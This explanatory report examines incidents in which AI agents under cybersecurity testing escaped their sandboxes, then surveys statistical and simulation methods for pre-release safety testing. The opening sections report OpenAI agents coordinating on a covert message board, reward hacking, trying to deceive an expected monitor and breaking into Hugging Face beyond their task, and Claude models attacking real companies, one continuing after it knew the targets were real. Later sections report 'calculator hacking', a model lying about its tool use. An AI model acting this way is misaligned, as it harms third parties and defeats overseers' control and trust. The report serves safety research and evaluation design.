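The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. The next morning, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the work and began giving out assignments. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

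When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90 percent of them soon joined. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group.

### A check that did not exist

To complete an ExploitGym task, an agent must retrieve a piece of secret data, the "flag", by exploiting one particular flaw. The instructions said an agent would fail if it used any other method. But some of the flaws cannot be exploited, and the benchmark's developers estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

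The agents soon found a way to work out the flags without doing the tasks. METR believes they could have received full marks by submitting these flags. However, the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a second model would read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but because the agents expected one, hundreds of them spent days on ways to deceive the second model.

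METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked, while OpenAI's report says they were trying to find or steal solutions. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Under either explanation, the agents were reward hacking as a group. If they had known how simple the scoring was, they might have submitted the flags without breaking in, and OpenAI would have had inflated test results.

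METR's counts are more certain than its account of motives. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. The investigators had data on a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. This included more than a thousand very long records, too many to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and found that these agents made several errors. About 7 percent of the records contained false entries that the original agents had inserted, though all the ones that METR found were small and obvious tests.

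### Four assumptions and the people who saw them fail

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Most of the contributing factors were useful on their own. Customers want agents that persist and cooperate, a coding agent needs software packages, and a test of maximum ability needs a generous budget.

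Training had also encouraged the unwanted combination. In one earlier task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent did so by taking control of parts of the system outside its task, and it received a reward. OpenAI believes that practice with an official collaboration tool similarly taught the model to look for unofficial ones.

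The test environment depended on at least four assumptions:

| Assumption | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate sandboxes work alone | They exchanged messages through a service they shared | An internal team around 26 May, and security responders on 27 June |
| Agents without a direct connection stay off the internet | They reached it in May and again from 8 July | The same internal team in May, and Hugging Face after the July break-in |
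| The intended method can solve each task | No model ever solved 198 of them | The benchmark's developers, who had warned that some were impossible |
| The repairs of early July had solved the problem | Agents were communicating again about a day after testing resumed | OpenAI, after an alarm on 19 July |

Not every part of this system worked, because the agents got onto the internet by exploiting flaws in the package service that its maker did not know about. But they built the first message board, in May, without exploiting any flaw, using the access that OpenAI had given them for installing packages. The board is therefore the clearer example of a failure between working parts, since the break-in also involved ordinary bugs.

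OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the service down, and responders then discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. By OpenAI's account, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the board or understand its importance.

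Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, and realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably involved. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

### Anthropic's open connection

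After OpenAI announced the incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of those runs Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident occurred in April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not detected anything.

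In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden flag. The prompt told Claude that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. The prompt would have been accurate in a closed environment. An open environment might have been acceptable if the prompt had described it correctly and stated which systems were off limits.

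Three models behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it turned to the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it continued anyway.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems installed and ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
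- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That is a fair description of how they began, since Claude acted on false information from its developers, much as the Mars Polar Lander's software acted on a false signal of landing. The description is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising the truth. Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

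OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier, and they understood that they were going beyond their task. Claude used a connection that someone had left open and mostly treated what it found as part of the exercise. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which an agent had interpreted an instruction too broadly.

### Which of these were normal accidents

Anthropic's incidents do not fit Perrow's definition of a normal accident, in which small failures in a complex, tightly coupled system interact in a way no one could foresee. A wrong setting left the machines online, and someone could have discovered this before the tests by trying to open any outside web page. The shared company name was a coincidence, but it would have done no harm if the machines had been offline.

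The attack on Hugging Face comes closer, because it would have been hard to predict that hundreds of agents would attack another company to learn about an imaginary check. The package service also illustrates Perrow's warning about safety devices. OpenAI had introduced it partly so that agents would not need to contact public software sites directly, but it became their main route to the internet.

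The evidence of tight coupling is mixed. After an agent found a first way into Hugging Face on the morning of 11 July, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent the same day, which left people little time to react. But OpenAI had six weeks between the first internal sighting in May and the restart in July, and stopping a test is much safer than stopping the cooling of a reactor.

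For an accident to count as normal, Perrow also required that everyone try hard to play safe. He defended the neglect of a memo before Three Mile Island on the grounds that the mistake was clear only in hindsight. That defence partly covers the decision of 27 June, since suspicious network activity is not surprising in a test of hacking ability. It is much weaker after 5 July, when responders had found that an intruder controlled the package service. By Perrow's later standard, resuming testing two days afterwards looks more like a failure of management than a normal accident. The agents' exact aims were unforeseeable, but their communication and internet access were known problems by then.

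OpenAI has since removed the package service from the agents' environment and is adding several independent layers of isolation. Removing the service follows Perrow's advice to divide systems into separate modules. The added layers should make a single flaw less serious, although each is also another part that can interact with the rest.

### Testing the whole system

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They distinguish three levels: the model, the agent (a model with its memory and tools), and the deployed system of agents and people. Established methods rely on evidence from one level carrying over to the next. The review found this assumption less reliable for agents, because some behaviour appears only in the assembled system, and outputs that are each valid can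 conflict when combined. It concludes that the record does not support broad claims about how such systems will behave. Narrower claims remain possible where the methods are mature, such as claims about a limited set of missions or how much results vary between runs.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks outside infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the harness and system prompt that OpenAI uses in its products. A rate measured with one harness may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves with another. The finding is reassuring about those products, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it had already seen.

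Several proposals would test agents together. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, collect some of them as additions to an existing security guide:

- Chaos engineering means causing failures on purpose, such as delayed or corrupted messages, to see whether the rest of the system copes.
- A method called NetSafe plants false or harmful content in some agents and measures how far it spreads through networks of different shapes.
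- Simulations give agents missing information, interruptions or noisy inputs. A good system should still reach its goal, and the other agents should catch one agent's mistake.
- Coordination scores measure whether a team finishes its task, how much communication it needs, and how consistently its members agree. Strong agreement can also be a sign of collusion.

These ideas are at an early stage. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe chaos engineering for language-model agents as ongoing work, and much of their list is suggestions. Success on a cooperative game is weak evidence of whether agents will cooperate when they are supposed to work alone. To validate a simulation, researchers would have to compare its predictions with what the real system later did in use.

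The events of July suggest that a useful simulation would have to be long. The agent that founded the main board asked other agents for help seven hours after discovering that it could leave notes. A test with ExploitGym's usual limit of two hours would have ended before the first message. OpenAI also found that agents that could work longer were more likely to join the board.

The simulation would have to be large as well. Suppose one agent in 5,000 would start a message board if it had the chance, and the agents act independently until then. A test with 50 agents would have about a 1 percent chance of including at least one such agent, compared with 98 percent for a run with 20,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small trial could look safe when a full-scale run would almost certainly fail.

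Large simulations are expensive and risky. Both companies' agents did their damage during tests. Anthropic points out that internet access makes a test both more realistic and more dangerous, and says the field still has to discuss how to weigh the two. An agent that keeps memories between sessions also changes after the test, even if nobody updates it. Richard and colleagues recommend naming someone responsible for the uncertainty that testing cannot remove, and setting conditions under which approval to use the system expires.

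## What tests before release can show

Statistics can put a number on part of the uncertainty that testing leaves. Suppose a system fails at random on a fraction p of requests, and testers run n independent trials without a single failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

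When a series of trials produces no failures, statisticians estimate the highest plausible failure rate by dividing three by the number of trials, which they call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a serious complication with a particular operation. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean a million failures in every billion requests.

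### Failure rates too low to measure

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs, such as those that control aircraft, that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A program that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

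Two shortcuts do not help much. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

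When AI developers put a filter and a monitor around a model, a request that gets past one safeguard may be the kind that gets past the others. Developers face the same temptation to multiply the three failure rates, but this assumes that the failures are independent and can understate the chance that all three occur together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a bound for separately tested components that does not assume independence. If a system fails only when every component fails, the bound gives no advantage over testing the whole system.

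Butler and Finelli's argument concerns extreme requirements, and testing can still be useful. They calculate that a system receiving one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing to show that it meets the same standard, if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. Developers can also run many copies of a language model at once, and many of the faults they look for occur more than once in 100,000 answers.

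### What a clean benchmark proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers is either an acceptable p_s or an unacceptable p_u. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds that the rate is unacceptable by

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}$$

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Let Λ be the probability of a clean result (no failures) at the higher of two possible failure rates, divided by its probability at the lower rate. If the rates are 0.5 and 1 percent, Λ is about 0.07, so a clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate. For a rarer harm, with rates of 0.05 and 0.1 percent, Λ is 0.77 and a clean result changes the odds only slightly.

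A test often provides less evidence than its number of prompts suggests, because test writers produce many prompts from one template and a model tends to respond to them similarly. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones.

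Published results do not always show how often a model's responses are harmful. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. It sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were more harmful than the refusal. The number of harmful responses is what matters for release, because users usually see one response to a prompt rather than five.

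A clean record also gives no evidence about how a system handles requests unlike those in the test. By one measure of wording, prompts from AdvBench and a similar set called HarmBench resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Kaur notes that the user queries were mostly ordinary, so the benchmarks may still be close to what attackers write. There is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

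### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

Developers can fix a failure once they know about it, so they may care less about the total failure rate than about the chance of a new kind of failure. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will be from an unrecorded species. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of species caught exactly once by the total number of animals caught. If 10,000 test sessions reveal 12 kinds of failure that each occurred exactly once, the next session has about a 0.12 percent chance of revealing a new kind.

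This estimate assumes a fixed number of sessions, but a developer will probably check the results every evening and stop when they look good. Each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs an upper bound that holds simultaneously at every point in testing, with a confidence level chosen in advance. The developer can then stop whenever the bound falls below an acceptable level. On records of real coding sessions, this bound was tighter than one based on Good–Turing, even when the Good–Turing bound made no allowance for repeated checks.

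The method needs test sessions that resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. It also needs a rule for what counts as a new failure, and one sensible rule is to count any failure that the existing safeguards would not have handled. The bound applies to the probability of a new failure, not its severity, so a low value is not very reassuring if the next new failure could delete a database.

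### Forecasting the worst request

A request that produces a harmless answer today may produce a harmful one on the thousandth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this fact to forecast failures that have not yet occurred in testing. Their Gumbel-tail method takes its name from a distribution that the extremes of many random quantities follow. It has five steps:

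1. For each of m test requests, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Select the ten highest scores. Among 1,000 requests, the highest score marks the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest marks the top 1 in 100.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of requests that score above ψ.
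5. To forecast the worst of n requests, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, then convert it back into a probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Suppose that among 1,000 requests, the highest probability of a failure is 0.001 and the tenth-highest is 0.00001. A line through those two points predicts that the highest probability will be 0.016 among 10,000 requests and 0.083 among 100,000. A developer who had sampled each of the 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no failures.

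Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error, though, was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Most of the probabilities were so small that even a large factor made little absolute difference. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the top ten.

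Small chances of failure add up over many requests, as they do over repeated attempts at one task. Forecasts of this combined risk from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but misses the same information in other wordings. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The prediction depends heavily on which ten requests rank highest, and the researchers checked it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They also drew both sets of requests from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

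Sampling can be expensive when harmful answers are very rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost by altering a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They sample from this unsafe version, Q, and then correct for the alteration to estimate the rate in the original, P:

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim Q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}[o \text{ is harmful}]\,\frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}\right]$$

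If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those is 10,000 times less probable under the original model, then about one in 20,000 of the original's answers is harmful. A few hundred samples from the altered model may be enough to estimate this rate. The estimate can be too low if the original fails in ways that the altered model rarely does.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

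The surest way to get realistic test requests is to take them from users. In deployment simulation, developers have a candidate model answer messages from past conversations to estimate how it will behave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how they did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the candidate write the next answer. An automated audit searched these answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. For each known kind, a grader running on GPT-5 Thinking labelled the answers, and the share it marked as bad was the forecast. After release, the researchers applied the same graders to real traffic and compared the results with the forecasts.

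The study used about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about a tool's results. It left out business customers, developers who call the models directly, and conversations with attached files.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the forecasts for GPT-5.4 pre-registered. The researchers registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The later forecasts are therefore a fair test of the method, but they came too late to influence the decision to release. The forecasts for earlier models were all retrospective.

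### How accurate the forecasts were

In 13 comparisons, the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92 percent), and OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, did so in 7 (54 percent). Only four of the 13 come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content, on which it gave every model a score of zero and so predicted no change. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the older test 16 times. The older test covers only disallowed content. Over the full range of misbehaviour, the simulation got the direction of the larger changes right 84 percent of the time.

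According to OpenAI, predicted rates are typically off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Some errors are about ten times larger. The table shows selected rates for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
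| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation clearly indicated that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as its predecessor. On the last three rows, assuming no change would have been more accurate. Across all 20 categories, the simulation beat that assumption in 11. It was slightly worse on average by the statistical score the researchers had chosen in advance, so their main hypothesis was not supported (p = 0.66). It did better than the older test in six of the nine categories that both covered (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they had to correct an error in the older test's forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

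OpenAI emphasises the categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. In eight of these 11 cases, the simulation beat the assumption of no change. This is a strength, since that assumption can never warn of anything. But nobody knows before a release which categories will change, so a developer who sees a forecast of a sharp rise has to decide whether it reflects a change in the model or an error in the simulation.

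To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own past conversations. Any difference from its real record then had to come from the simulation rather than from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had imitated the real service perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team had generated the answers with software that differed from the live product's and has since addressed the problem, so later forecasts may improve.

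### Calculator hacking and the limit of detection

GPT-5.1, unlike its predecessor, used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as a form of reward hacking. It was the only significant new misalignment the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. The automated audit found it when they later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, so the method would have revealed it before the actual release. Unlike an ordinary test, the audit did not require anyone to think of the problem beforehand, and the old conversations did not need to contain an example of it.

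This is encouraging, but it is a single retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour. Finding a behaviour is also evidently easier than predicting how often it will occur. The worst numerical forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the same behaviour, calculator hacking. The simulation predicted that it would become much rarer, but its rate tripled, to 21 times the prediction.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers infer that any new kind occurred in at most about 0.003 percent of cases. This assumes that the audit always catches a behaviour that appears at least ten times, and the one known success is weak evidence for that.

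OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs at exactly that rate has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 200,000 replayed messages, yet it would occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the imbalance afterwards. This would still miss a danger that arises only because the new model can do things the old one could not, since users of the old model had no reason to ask for them.

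### Imitating an agent's tools

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Rebuilding all of them is rarely practical, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some network services.

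They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to identify the real one. Without the extra help, it chose the simulation 11.6 percent of the time. With all of the help, it did so 49.5 percent of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 also produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. Nobody has yet published the harder test, which would compare a forecast for a new coding agent with its record after release. Each replay follows only one agent, so it could not have revealed the message board that OpenAI's agents built together in 2026.

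### Public conversations instead of private ones

Only developers have access to users' recent private conversations with their models. Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5 models to predict how often each would misbehave. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private data. Those based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9 percent of cases, better than chance but far from reliable.

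In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that 95 percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the conversations were at least a year older than the model.

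The method did much worse on the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tools and long tasks, where the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is to be expected, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but for concealed uncertainty it roughly tripled, since a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding doubts that appear only in its reasoning.

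### Red teams and automated auditors

Replayed conversations mostly come from people with ordinary purposes, whereas a red team acts as an attacker, trying to make the model misbehave and adjusting each attempt based on the last. One success that others can reproduce proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, but the model may still be capable of it even if every attempt fails.

A red team's failure to break a model is hard to interpret. Kaur proposes treating a whole campaign as one trial, since its attempts are not independent. Suppose a campaign would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 answers, all of them safe, to get equally strong evidence that a model gives unsafe answers 0.05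 percent of the time rather than 0.1 percent. But if the campaign would break both kinds of model 90 percent of the time, its failure is no evidence either way. The figure usually published is the share of attacks that succeed, which is not enough to tell these cases apart. Developers would also have to run the same campaign on a model known to have the weakness and on one known to be acceptable. Kaur reports that laboratories almost never publish the rates at which their campaigns break each kind.

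Language models can also write the attacks. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a cheap model that could write many attacks and a better one that could write fewer for the same money. Their choice was right in 63 percent of 223 comparisons, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, their choice was right 79 percent of the time.

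Anthropic's Petri tool automatically generates simulated conversations of many turns to test whether a model will deceive, resist oversight or help with misuse. Bloom, also from Anthropic, tests for a single behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour, and the tool generates scenarios to measure how often a model shows it.

Sheahan and Carroll compared Petri's published results with their own. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag answers as misaligned. For the 11 models in both sets of results, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order. This agreement is surprisingly close, given that Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios and the WildChat prompts come from everyday chats.

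The agreement has at least two possible explanations. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as invented facts and excessive compliance, and reflect rare, serious ones less than its scenarios suggest. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

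### When a model recognises a test

All these tests rely on a model behaving the same under test as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change how it behaves. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 percent of cases when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test, and that it recognises 95 percent of tests. The failure rate in testing would then be 0.05 percent. Testers would have a 22 percent chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials, in which case the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the true rate. Running more trials would give a more precise estimate of the 0.05 percent rate, not of the true rate.

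Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model read finished records and decide whether each came from a test. It correctly classified at least 98.9 percent of the records from conventional tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests. A monitor then searched the original model's reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment. It found them in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of alignment tests, depending on the type, and in 0.018 percent of real conversations. Another monitor found reasoning of any kind about oversight, which the researchers call metagaming, in 62 to 76 percent of alignment tests and 0.12 percent of real conversations.

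The first measure probably exaggerates the problem, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not have wondered about it while working. The other two miss any suspicion that the model does not write down. Simulated conversations came close to real ones on all three measures, which is a strong argument for using them. However, the researchers had GPT-5.2 continue its own earlier conversations, and a new model might notice that the previous answers are not in its own style.

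A model that thinks it is being tested does not always behave better. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package after wrongly deciding that it was in a simulation. A test that looks artificial can therefore make a model seem either safer or more dangerous than it is in use.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives a new model to a small share of users before everyone else. It tests the model with live tools and people who adapt to it, which a replay can only imitate. It also covers enough messages to expose some rare behaviours. If a service handles 100 million messages a day, a release to 1 percent of traffic covers a million a day. A behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages would appear about five times on the first day, though someone would still have to notice it. If a behaviour did not appear at all that day, its rate could still be three in a million, or 300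 cases a day after full release.

Jones and colleagues warn that a model can seem safe in a small trial and still fail once it handles billions of requests. They suggest applying their forecasts to live traffic to estimate how much longer a release can continue at low risk. Developers could update the forecast as requests came in, which would make unrepresentative tests less of a problem. The researchers have not tried this in a real release.

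A short stage can mislead because misbehaviour varies from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that its rate typically changed more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, partly because OpenAI adjusted system prompts. Developers who compare a new model with last month's figures could therefore blame it for a change it didn't cause. They can avoid this by comparing the trial group with users who still have the old model in the same week. If they check the results daily to decide whether to expand, they also need a bound that allows for repeated checks, like the one from Li, Hays and colleagues.

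Some faults appear only at full scale, as Anthropic found with its sampler bug, and a trial that counts users' approval can give a faulty model a better score, as OpenAI found with flattery. The first users also bear the risk. That may be acceptable for a model that sometimes uses a browser as a calculator, because the developer can restore the old model within a day. It is not acceptable for a failure that must never happen, such as giving someone working instructions for a biological weapon, because restoring the old model would not take the instructions back.

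## Inspecting the model and its training record

Tests that sample a model's answers can miss faults that the test requests don't trigger. Developers can also look for the causes of behaviour directly, in the model's internal calculations, the differences between two versions of the model, or the training data. Investigators need the model's parameters for this, and often an earlier version or the training data as well, which is more access than outsiders usually have.

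### Reading features from activations

Each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A single activation is rarely meaningful, because a network represents more concepts than the list has entries. Researchers usually assume that each concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across the whole list, and that only a few of these patterns are present at once.

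A sparse autoencoder, the tool OpenAI used to find features for a misaligned persona, tries to separate the patterns. It takes a list of activations x, calculates how strongly each of many candidate features is present, and sets all but the strongest to zero. It then rebuilds the list from the features that remain:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here f_i is the strength of feature i and d_i is its direction. Training adjusts the features until x̂ is as close as possible to x. A language model then reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and writes a short label for the feature. An auditor who enters a conversation gets a list of labelled features for each token.

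The labels can look convincing even when the features mean little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders whose feature directions or activation patterns were random instead of learned. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and did equally well when the researchers edited features to change a model's output. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that even autoencoders for language models with random parameters can get scores close to those for trained models. Trained features may still be meaningful, but a high interpretability score is poor evidence that they are.

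A newer tool, the natural-language autoencoder, describes a list of activations in ordinary prose. It is trained to write descriptions from which the activations can be reconstructed, which is a proxy for describing them truthfully. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this proxy by having a model score competing descriptions. The model scored the true description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored the true description above fluent versions altered to include one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. A description can therefore match the right activations and still contain false claims that are hard to detect.

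More training does not necessarily make these tools better for auditing. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested them on auditing tasks such as catching a model that had made something up without saying so. Every score improved early in training, but extended training made the results worse on some of the tasks. One would expect this when the training score does not fully measure how well the tool serves its purpose.

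### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A new model has too many features for anyone to check them all. Model diffing narrows the search to what has changed, much as programmers review the changes to a program instead of rereading all of it.

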